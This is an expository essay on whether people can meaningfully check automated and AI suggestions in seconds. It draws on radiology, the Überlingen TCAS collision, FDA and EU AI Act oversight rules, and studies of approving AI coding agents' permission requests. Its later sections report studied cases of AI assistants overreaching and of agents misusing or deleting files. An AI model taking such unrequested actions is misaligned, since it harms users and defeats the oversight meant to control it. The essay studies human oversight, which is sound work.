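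Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist, but rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. When the AI is confident that disease is absent, its prediction helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does even better and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the AI is unsure, the radiologist does better without seeing its prediction. Seeing the prediction also slowed the radiologists by about 4%. If missing a disease is harmful enough, the best policy sends about half the cases to radiologists, most of them without the AI's prediction.

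The radiologists had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, so a lack of time doesn't explain their mistakes. They were also far from simply passing on the AI's suggestions. But the experiment didn't test whether they would rely on the AI more, or ignore it altogether, if they had only three seconds. The advantage that the clinical history gives radiologists will shrink if developers give the AI the same information, which privacy rules and practical problems have made difficult.

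### Whether better design would restore checking

Bad design clearly contributed to some of the failures described so far. The number display in Rome was slow, and Three Mile Island had no water-level indicator. Many drug-interaction alerts also seem not to have been worth showing, since researchers judged most of the overrides they reviewed appropriate.

A made-up example shows how much false alarms matter. Out of 1,000 prescriptions, 10 are dangerous. The software flags 9 of those, but also 10% of the safe ones, which makes 99 false alarms. Only 1 warning in 12 is real, so a doctor who dismisses every warning without reading it is right 92% of the time. If the designers cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, there are about 10 false alarms and nearly half of the warnings are real, so reading them is worth the doctor's time.

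Doctors would probably accept more warnings after such a change, but only a rise in d′ would show that the new design had led them to check the warnings again.

Designers can also put the evidence next to the suggestion so that people don't have to search for it. They still have to read it, so some designers have tried forcing people to pause.

Agarwal and colleagues offer some support for the hope that better training or design would help. They estimate that having a radiologist work with AI would suit many more cases if radiologists correctly combined the AI's output with their own judgment. But they didn't test a remedy, and each of their radiologists had already seen 50 example cases with the AI's output and read about its accuracy before starting. Some could also earn a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, but the bonus made no significant difference.

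### What would count for and against the view

Both this view and the pessimistic one expect people to catch glaring errors, so a test between them has to use plausible errors. If trained people can check quickly, experienced professionals with a few seconds to respond should have a d′ clearly above zero on such errors, and novices should not. Professionals who get prompt feedback should do better than equally experienced ones who don't. When the person knows something the software doesn't, the two together should do better than either alone. Researchers can test this in live procedures, such as diagnosing polyps during a colonoscopy.

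The view would be hard to defend if experienced people rejected plausible wrong suggestions hardly more often than right ones, even with regular cues, prompt feedback, a clear screen and few false alarms. It would also weaken the view if experts spotted a problem at a glance when working alone but missed it when the screen showed a wrong suggestion. The glimpse experiments can't rule this out.

The design argument is the hardest to refute because its supporters can blame any failure on a flaw in the screen. They can make the argument testable by stating before a trial which design they consider good enough and what d′ they expect people to reach with it.

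## The view that the check belongs before or after the moment

Supporters of the third view would give up on the three-second check and move checking to when there is time for it. Engineers and regulators would test a system and set limits on what it can do before it runs. Someone could stop it while it runs, and people would review what it did afterwards, without time pressure. An early version of this view is Bainbridge's advice that a plant whose failures unfold within seconds should have a reliable automatic response or not be built.

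This view could be right even if people are good at quick checks, because a real skill, such as radiologists' ability to judge an image at a glance, may add little in the moment.

### Approving actions and supervising a system

An approver decides on each action before the system takes it, while a supervisor lets the system act and steps in when something looks wrong. Policies call both human oversight, but an approver needs evidence about one suggestion within seconds, and a supervisor needs to notice a pattern and have a safe way to stop the system.

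Suppose an AI takes one action every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour, and a faulty update makes one in ten of them wrong. An approver as good as reviewer A, who rejected 60% of wrong suggestions, would let through 48 of the hour's 120 errors and reject 60 correct actions. A supervisor who takes five minutes to notice the problem and stop the system would let through about 10 errors, but the rest of the hour's work would have to wait.

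Now suppose the software is working normally, and one action in 100 is wrong for no particular reason. The approver would catch about 7 of the 12 errors and reject 66 correct actions. The supervisor would catch none, because there is no pattern to notice. Limits might stop a few of the 12. For example, trading software might refuse an order above a set size, or a prescribing system might refuse an extreme dose. The rest would go through, though someone might find them later.

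A stop button therefore helps against failures that repeat or build up, but not against a single action that does all its damage at once.

### An instruction that pilots must follow

Airliners carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose designers decided that pilots should act on its instructions without checking them first. Engineers wrote out all of its rules, so Bainbridge's doubts about checking a computer apply to it directly.

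The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains how the collision-avoidance system works. Each aircraft's computer exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until they are closest to each other. Above 20,000 feet, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" when 48 seconds remain. They should then look for the other aircraft but not change course. At 35 seconds they get a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". They should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds, without asking air traffic control first.

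The computers on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" when the other hears "descend". A pilot who does the opposite of what the computer instructs may fly into the path of the other aircraft, whose crew is following its instructions.

This happened over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was handling both while guiding a late arrival on a different screen. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's visual conflict warning.

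Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, its crew heard "climb" from TCAS while the Boeing's crew heard "descend". The Boeing's pilot began to descend. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, whose equipment didn't show TCAS instructions, repeated the order to descend and told them that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, when it was actually coming from their left. The copilot mentioned the instruction to climb again five seconds before the collision, which killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

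The Tupolev's crew didn't relay the machine's instruction. They received two conflicting instructions, had no time to find out which was right, and followed the air traffic controller's. Both crews were following their training. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to air traffic control, while the Boeing's operator used US guidance that put TCAS first. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, lists the contradictory rules among the causes.

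The rule that pilots should follow TCAS existed before Überlingen, but not everywhere. Three months after the accident, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them. The agency adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, and they took effect that November. In its final report, the BFU proposed wording that left pilots very little to decide: they should respond to TCAS immediately unless that would endanger the aircraft, and never manoeuvre opposite to its instruction.

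A pilot can't find out within five seconds what the other crew is about to do, but the two computers have already coordinated their instructions. This is a better argument for the rule that pilots should always follow the machine than one accident in which the machine was right, because a single case doesn't prove the rule.

### Pilots often don't follow it

A rule like this works only if people obey it. Drozdowski and Michalski, analysts at Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, used radar data from nine million flight hours to check whether pilots do. In *What's Going On Up There?*, they classified only 38% of advisories as followed. For another 58%, pilots ignored the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still responding incorrectly to almost a third.

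Some of these pilots were probably trying to comply but were too slow or too gentle. A Eurocontrol analysis reported by FlightGlobal found that about half of pilots didn't climb or descend fast enough when instructed to. But opposite reactions, the most dangerous kind, reached 22%.

Pilots themselves report far fewer failures. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots, who said they had not followed 15% of advisories. The main reason, in 45% of those cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft.

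A pilot who sees the other aircraft and decides that the instruction is unnecessary may be checking it, but these figures can't confirm that because they don't separate needless advisories from necessary ones. They are still evidence against the idea that people with only seconds to act will accept whatever the machine proposes, since many of these pilots did something else even though an explicit rule required them to follow the advisory.

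Airbus went further and equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the manoeuvre without the pilot doing anything. According to 50SkyShades' *Risks From In-Flight Pilot Error Persist*, one reason was concern that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly.

### The FDA's test for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To be exempt, the software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that it is intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software when making decisions about a patient.

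The guidance now in force, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), treats software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" as failing that criterion because a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendations". FDA adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, citing only Cummings's 2004 paper.

Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid FDA oversight, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Software that sounds an alarm for sepsis or a stroke is also a regulated device.

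If software fails the test, the FDA doesn't accept the clinician's review as a substitute for its own oversight, though failing doesn't ban the software. For many devices, that oversight includes a review before they go on sale. This is close to what supporters of the third view recommend, but the guidance is not legally binding.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. At a public briefing in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that use in acute care doesn't by itself determine this, and that some predictions about the next 24 hours might not count as time-critical.

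The test also depends on how much time the decision allows, which can be much more than a clinician takes. Under the guidance, drug-interaction warnings can go unregulated if they meet the fourth criterion. A warning can meet that criterion no matter how quickly doctors close it, so the FDA's reasoning covers imposed deadlines but not cases where clinicians choose to respond quickly.

The FDA is considering a different scale for devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a proposal to assess these devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output would do.

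### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law takes a broader approach. Article 14 of the AI Act, published in its current form in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, education and border control. Companies must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

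- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

The power to override an output suits an approver, and the stop button suits a supervisor. Article 14 doesn't specify which role a person should have, and it sets no minimum time for review. But it requires oversight to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a regulator could argue that three seconds is too short for effective oversight.

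The EU's AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Such a rule delays action until the check is done, which is possible with a suspected match but not with an aircraft 35 seconds away.

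Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the Act's clause on automation bias as requiring providers to enable awareness of the bias. This is less than the clause may seem to require, and awareness doesn't give a hurried person any more time or evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier also find that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them.

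Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier delayed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

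### Unforeseen errors, lasting harm and lost skill

Critics of this view object that limits catch only the errors somebody foresaw. TCAS's designers, for example, assumed that crews would not manoeuvre against an advisory. When the Tupolev's crew did, both aircraft descended, and the Boeing's pilots heard "increase descent" while the Tupolev's heard "increase climb". Reversing the two instructions might have helped, and engineers later changed the software to allow more reversals of this kind, in a version published in 2008.

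Supporters can reply that a limit on outcomes works without anyone foreseeing the cause of an error. A maximum order size blocks an oversized order whether it came from a typing mistake or a software fault. But it won't stop a wrong order of normal size. That order would look plausible, so a hurried approver would probably miss it too, unless they had information the system lacked.

Review after the event can't undo the harm. It can prevent the next accident, but only if people learn the lesson in time. In January 2001, seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, a Japanese controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS instructed the 747 to climb and the other aircraft to descend, but the 747's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The pilots could see each other, and the 747 dived under the other aircraft, seriously injuring nine people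 on board. Japanese investigators recommended that pilots always comply with TCAS, but they issued the recommendation a few weeks after Überlingen. Later review is therefore best suited to harm that is small or reversible. For anything worse, people who hold this view have to rely on tests and limits beforehand, or on not using the system.

The third objection is that a person who never decides anything loses the skill to step in. The usual answer is to practise in a simulator, as Bainbridge recommended. The *TCAS RA Survey* gives this some support, since it found that pilots who get no warning in training that an advisory is coming tend to react better in real flights. But training is patchy, and pilots practise some of the rarer and more demanding advisories only about 30% of the time. Simulator training also teaches pilots to obey a machine quickly, so it may do little to help them recognise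 when the machine is wrong.

### How to test this view

If the view is right, people should catch more of the same errors when reviewing them without a deadline than with only a few seconds. Removing the quick approval step should do little extra harm where good tests, limits and a working stop button are already in place. And where the machine is more accurate than the person, a firm rule to follow it should give better results than letting people choose.

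This view would be hard to defend if hurried approvers regularly stopped harmful, plausible, one-off errors that the limits had allowed, because a supervisor can't catch those errors and a later reviewer finds them too late.

The first prediction is less certain than it seems. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had no time limit and still combined the AI's predictions with their own judgement badly. Moving the check to a calmer moment gives people time to look for evidence, but they still have to use that time and weigh the evidence correctly.

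## Whether the deadline itself makes people follow the AI

People in many experiments overruled an AI that was right, but perhaps only because they had time to. Researchers can test this by giving people the same task and the same AI but different amounts of time. If a deadline makes people simply pass on the AI's suggestions, those with less time should accept more of them, and their results should be closer to the AI's.

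### Experiments that shortened the time limit

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with help from software, varying the software's reliability and the time available. People under time pressure depended on the software more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and made them worse when it wasn't. Rice and colleagues saw time pressure as a possible way to get people to use good automation they would otherwise ignore.

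This pattern would appear if a deadline only made people more willing to accept advice, so it doesn't show that they got worse at telling good advice from bad.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reaches a similar conclusion about facial recognition software. The earlier studies it reviews show why the length of the limit matters. People who work at their own pace take five or six seconds on average to decide whether two faces match. In one study, participants were about 60% accurate after seeing the faces for a fifth of a second and nearly 90% accurate after two seconds, about as good as with no limit. Other studies found that a two-second limit still reduced accuracy somewhat. A ten-second limit would put little pressure on people doing this task, but it could be severe for a task that involves reading.

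In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, while others had a highly reliable or a less reliable aid. In one experiment, those with an aid saw its advice before they inspected the image, and the shorter limit hurt performance with or without the aid. In another, they saw the advice afterward, and the shorter limit hurt only those working alone.

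Later researchers have cited this study for opposite conclusions. Rosbach and colleagues list it among those that found less reliance on automation under time pressure. Salatino and colleagues use it to illustrate overreliance, adding that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. Rieger and Manzey themselves emphasise how well people performed, which doesn't show how often they followed the aid.

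In their results, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and the shorter limit never improved overall performance. If people had simply passed on the aid's answers when they had 4.5 seconds, they would have matched it, so the deadline did not fully stop them from interfering.

Rice and colleagues found that time pressure could help, while Rieger and Manzey found that it never did. A likely explanation, which neither study tests directly, is that a deadline makes people rely on the software more but also makes their own inspection worse. If the software is very good and people had been ignoring it, relying on it more can outweigh the poorer inspection. Otherwise, the two effects may cancel out or the result may be worse.

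In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject software's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. Making the automation more transparent helped in general but did not offset the harm from the shorter limit, so designers may not be able to restore checking by putting more evidence next to the suggestion.

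### How far people move towards the AI's answer

In most of these experiments, people either accept or reject advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked their pathology experts for percentages, so they could also measure how far each expert moved towards the AI. The experts had a time limit for half of the 20 images, both when working alone and when using the AI.

The usual measure of such movement is the *weight of advice*:

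weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and the expert settles on 50%. The expert has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. An expert who ignores the AI gets 0, and one who adopts its estimate gets 1. An expert who moves away from the advice, to 36%, gets −0.2. The formula is undefined when the AI's estimate equals the expert's first one, because the divisor is zero.

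Rosbach and colleagues also describe a variant that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's figure. The example again gives 0.5, from 10 ÷ (10 + 10). But the variant ignores direction, so an expert who moved away from the AI, from 40% to 30%, would score 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25, and would appear to have followed the advice a little.

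The time limit did not make experts abandon right answers for wrong advice more often than the roughly 7% reported earlier. But their average reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. In the example, that increase would move the final answer from 49.6% to 50.8%. When experts followed wrong advice, their answers were further from the truth with the time limit than without it.

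On average, participants moved 54% of the way towards the AI's suggestion, far less than if they had simply relayed it. Earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, but family doctors who estimated cancer risk with an AI's help also averaged 54%.

Relying more on the AI when hurried can also be the right thing to do. If the errors of the person and the AI are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is:

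(person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the person and the AI make equally large errors, the best weight to give the AI is 0.5. If a deadline doubles the person's typical error, the best weight rises to 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. By this standard, a hurried expert who raises the AI's weight from 0.48 to 0.54 may be relying on it too little. Time pressure made the experts' unaided estimates worse, and the AI offset some of that damage. But an expert who gives all of the AI's advice more weight also moves further towards it when it is wrong. To find out whether the deadline impaired checking, researchers would need to compare the weight people gave to good and bad advice.

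The rise from 0.48 to 0.54 is also hard to attribute entirely to the AI, because no group made a second estimate without it. People who judge the same image twice rarely give exactly the same answer. An expert whose first estimate was far off would probably come closer to the truth on a second attempt anyway, and therefore closer to the AI's estimate, which is usually about right. If hurried first estimates are further off, this could account for some of the increase.

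The deadline was one of several influences. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

### Seeing the advice before or after a first judgement

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters when people see the AI's answer. Participants played doctors who chose a medicine for each sick alien by applying rules to its symptoms. One group had no AI, one saw its recommendation and explanation straight away, one saw them only after giving a first answer, and one got a random mix. Participants under time pressure saw one countdown for the whole session and another meant to hurry them through each puzzle.

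In the larger of two experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people each worked either with or without the timers throughout. With the timers, people who saw the AI's answer first were faster than the other groups and overrelied on it more. The researchers did not see this difference among people who worked without the timers.

Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments partly support this, since time pressure did no harm when people using an aid had inspected the image first. People who have already formed a judgement can compare it with the AI's answer, whereas hurried people, according to the time-budget argument, have nothing to compare. Forming that first judgement also takes time, though, so organisations that build it into a two-step workflow have to make time for it.

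The smaller experiment, with 159 people, switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Introducing time pressure changed how people behaved, but removing it changed little. People may therefore carry habits from hurried work into work where they could slow down. This could explain some of the speed that looks self-chosen, such as how quickly people close pop-ups.

People also differed in how much they overrelied on the AI, and Swaroop and colleagues could predict someone's overreliance in the second half of a session from the first half. In the mixed group of the larger experiment, people who overrelied less did better than either unaided people or the AI alone, while those who overrelied more did not. An average for everyone under a deadline can therefore hide the difference between people who check well and people who hardly check at all.

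### Thinking longer without checking better

If a short deadline were the main obstacle, people who took longer should resist wrong advice better. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, gave people a reason to take longer. The 52 online participants looked at pictures of invented creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had a made-up bone disease. They judged 40 pictures alone and then again with an AI that was right on 28 of them. Johnson told one group that the disease was life-threatening and that they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The other group heard that the disease was mild, and had a smaller bonus and an easier target. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

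With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each decision than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it made more mistakes on the pictures that the AI had got wrong. When people had answered correctly on their own and the AI was wrong, the typical member of the low-stakes group kept the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 33% in the high-stakes group. This last difference fell just short of statistical significance.

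In the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time, but the odds of accepting the AI's correction of a wrong answer fell by about 40%. People who took longer were more likely to keep their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong, which isn't the same as checking the AI's advice. In the high-stakes group, Johnson's estimates imply no link between time and resisting wrong advice.

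Johnson suggests that people may have been too unsure of their own judgement to go against the AI, or may have wanted to share responsibility with it. Both explanations fit the argument that following the AI is safer for the reviewer. The study can't show that thinking longer caused any of this, since people also take longer over hard pictures. But it shows that having time and a reason to use that time isn't enough to make people check well.

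### Permission requests with no deadline

AI agents are a better test of what happens without a deadline, because a permission request usually stays on the screen until the person answers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The company calls this approval fatigue, and it resembles the alert fatigue that drug warnings cause in hospitals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent were approving 97% of permission requests by August 2026.

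Most of the commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic's figure for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans for the work. Neither decision has a deadline, so time pressure can't explain the gap. Users see far fewer plans than commands, and a plan is easier to judge than a line of code. They may also reject a safe plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

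Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. They rejected it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Nobody can calculate their d′ without knowing how many harmless commands they rejected.

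Anthropic reports that about half of the active users of its command-line tool have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for permission, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

### Approving what the assistant was not asked to do

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the US who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and personal data. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet. All participants saw the same descriptions in everyday language.

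One group had to approve or deny every action. In the second group, an AI approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | AI screens first | Set rules first |
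|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time per request | about 8 seconds | about 12 seconds | about 9 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

In the group that set rules, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still asked to make most of the decisions. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every overreaching action of that kind without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

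However, 133 out of 148 is a poor measure of checking. The group that had to approve every action blocked the largest share of overreaching actions, but all 96 that went ahead in that group had necessarily been approved.

That group rejected about 60% of the overreaching actions and only about 6% of the required ones, a d′ of roughly 1.8. These rates nearly match those of the made-up reviewer A, and the d′ is about four times the figure for advice in general. People with no technical training could tell the two kinds of action apart while taking about eight seconds per request, enough time to read about 30 words at ordinary speed.

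Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned tasks as overreaching, but a participant might have been happy to have travel insurance. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would object to. Other approvals are harder to excuse because they went against participants' own rules. Before the simulated day, participants in the rules group said what the assistant should be allowed to do. They later approved 24 of 56 requests for overreaching actions that they had said it should never take.

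Fatigue probably doesn't explain the rules group's high approval rate, because they saw fewer requests than the people who approved everything. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's design can't show this. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because people in the rules group saw requests only for actions they had chosen to be asked about. Yan added participants to that group after the original random assignment, but found a similar gap in how much overreach people blocked among the first 94 participants. Nobody in the study risked real money or data.

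### Requests that don't show what will happen

Yan's participants could read that an action would spend $25, but programmers often get much less informative requests. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of an agent that asks to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises any code in the file. Reading the request slowly wouldn't help, because it doesn't show what that code does.

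Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files or having flaws that could let them do so. The way people reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, sometimes by turning on a "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request didn't tell the user enough, and some reports had both problems. So in most of these cases, the user had already given up checking individual actions, rather than failing to spot an error in a few seconds. Zhong and colleagues argue that people do this because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

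The counts don't show how common either problem is, because people post about agents that wipe a drive but rarely about requests they sensibly refused. Besides the reviewers, mistakes by the AI model were a factor in 168 reports, and the software that runs its commands was a factor in 218.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true figure is higher.

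Their answers also suggest that people still use some judgement even when they approve nearly everything. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds said they do so when a request is unexpected. This could work well if the dangerous requests stand out, but it would fail with a command that looks routine, such as "python3 setup.py".

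Interviewees also described time pressure, but it came from their working day rather than from the request itself, so people can be in a hurry even when a request has no countdown. One practitioner with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a faster tool.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more of an agent's actions automatically but also interrupt it more often. These users have moved from approving single actions to supervising the system, as the third view recommends.

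### How much of this is the clock

Laboratory experiments suggest that a deadline makes people rely on an AI somewhat more, especially when they see its answer before forming their own. The effect seems modest in the most direct measurement, where the pathologists' reliance rose by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 and they didn't abandon right answers more often. These experiments mostly used limits of 4.5 seconds or more, so a shorter limit could have a larger effect.

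Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands without a countdown, so a deadline can't explain those approvals. The number of requests in a session explains only part of the rate. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on and about 95% after 50 requests. If the early figure shows how people behave before they get tired, fatigue within the session added about 12 percentage points. That estimate is uncertain because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Professional testers may also have brought a habit of approving from their normal work, in which case the volume of requests matters more than it appears to here.

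Most of the failure must then come from something that was there from the start. Uninformative requests are a plausible cause, because Yan's participants rejected about 60% of overreaching actions described in everyday language, while the testers caught 14% of dangerous commands. But the two studies differ in other ways. Yan's participants only had to supervise, while the testers were in the middle of a coding task.

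Dangerous requests were also much rarer for the testers than in Yan's study, where 7 of the 18 actions were overreaching. If wrongly approving an action is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a reviewer in that study should reject when the evidence favours "wrong" by a factor of about 1.6. If only one request in 50 is dangerous, the factor is 49. The same level of suspicion would then be justified only if approving a dangerous command were about 30 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. Deleting a company's data may well be that bad, but people who have seen nothing go wrong in hundreds of requests may not think of it that way.

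To separate these causes, researchers would have to show people the same dangerous command in code or in everyday language, early or late in a session, and with or without a countdown. None of these studies did this. So far, the evidence suggests that time pressure causes a small part of the problem when there is a deadline, and hardly any of it when a request waits for an answer, apart from the hurry people bring with them.

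## How clinicians handle warnings they close within seconds

Like permission requests from AI agents, warnings on a doctor's screen usually stay open until the doctor responds, and researchers have studied these warnings for much longer. When a doctor selects a drug and a dose, the software checks the drug against the patient's allergies and other medicines. If it finds a listed conflict, a warning interrupts the order. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, warnings about drug interactions describe the possible harm and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping one of the drugs. The doctor then changes the order, cancels it or overrides the warning.

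Most of these warnings come from fixed rules, not learned models. If two drugs are on the list together, the warning appears, even if the doctor has safely prescribed the pair for years. The research therefore shows how people treat machine warnings in general, and some of it may not apply to AI. A fixed rule produces the same message every time, so doctors can learn to recognise it at a glance. That is harder when a language model writes a new message for each patient.

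### How long the warnings stay open

McDaniel and colleagues timed how long 25,965 drug-interaction alerts stayed open at an American children's hospital. The median *dwell time*, from an alert appearing to its being closed, was 8 seconds. Prescribers took about 7 seconds over the most frequent alerts and 11 over those that came up only once.

Clinicians close other kinds of pop-up faster. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) timed 1.2 million pop-ups of the 75 most common kinds at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of those for inpatients and 39% of those for outpatients in under three seconds. Most of the pop-ups had little to do with danger. One, for example, reminded the doctor to offer sunglasses to a patient with dilated eyes. The study left out drug-interaction alerts because the software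 didn't record their timing accurately.

The sunglasses reminder is seven words long, so a doctor could read it in two seconds. A 36-word message about a missing weight, which the software needed to calculate doses, would take nine seconds at an ordinary reading speed. The median inpatient pop-up in that category stayed open for 2.1 seconds. Most clinicians can't have read such a message to the end, though anyone who had seen it before needed only to recognise it.

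Clinicians could easily have spent more time on each pop-up. The median clinician saw 12 a month and spent 49 seconds a month on those for inpatients and 28 seconds on those for outpatients. Ten seconds for each of the 12 would have taken two minutes. The busiest 5% of clinicians saw 169 a month on average and spent 13 minutes on them. Ten seconds each would have taken 28 minutes, or little more than a minute per working day. Clinicians therefore mostly choose to go this fast, although a doctor may be in a hurry for other reasons. Elias and colleagues suspect that clinicians resent the interruption more than the time it takes.

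Doctors take longer over messages they can open when they choose. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that didn't interrupt anyone. After opening one, doctors went straight to the patient's record about a third of the time, and more than half the time if the alert recommended a medicine. When they didn't go to the record, they still kept the alert on the screen for a median of 15 seconds.

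The Duke clinicians also slowed down for warnings about patient safety, which stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as the rest. This suggests that they noticed what kind of warning they were seeing. But safety warnings, about 4% of the total, were also more likely to require a typed reply or a changed order, which takes longer even if the clinician doesn't think about the warning. Inpatient pop-ups that required a typed or menu reply stayed open for about 7 seconds, compared with just over 2 for those that needed one click.

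### What override rates leave out

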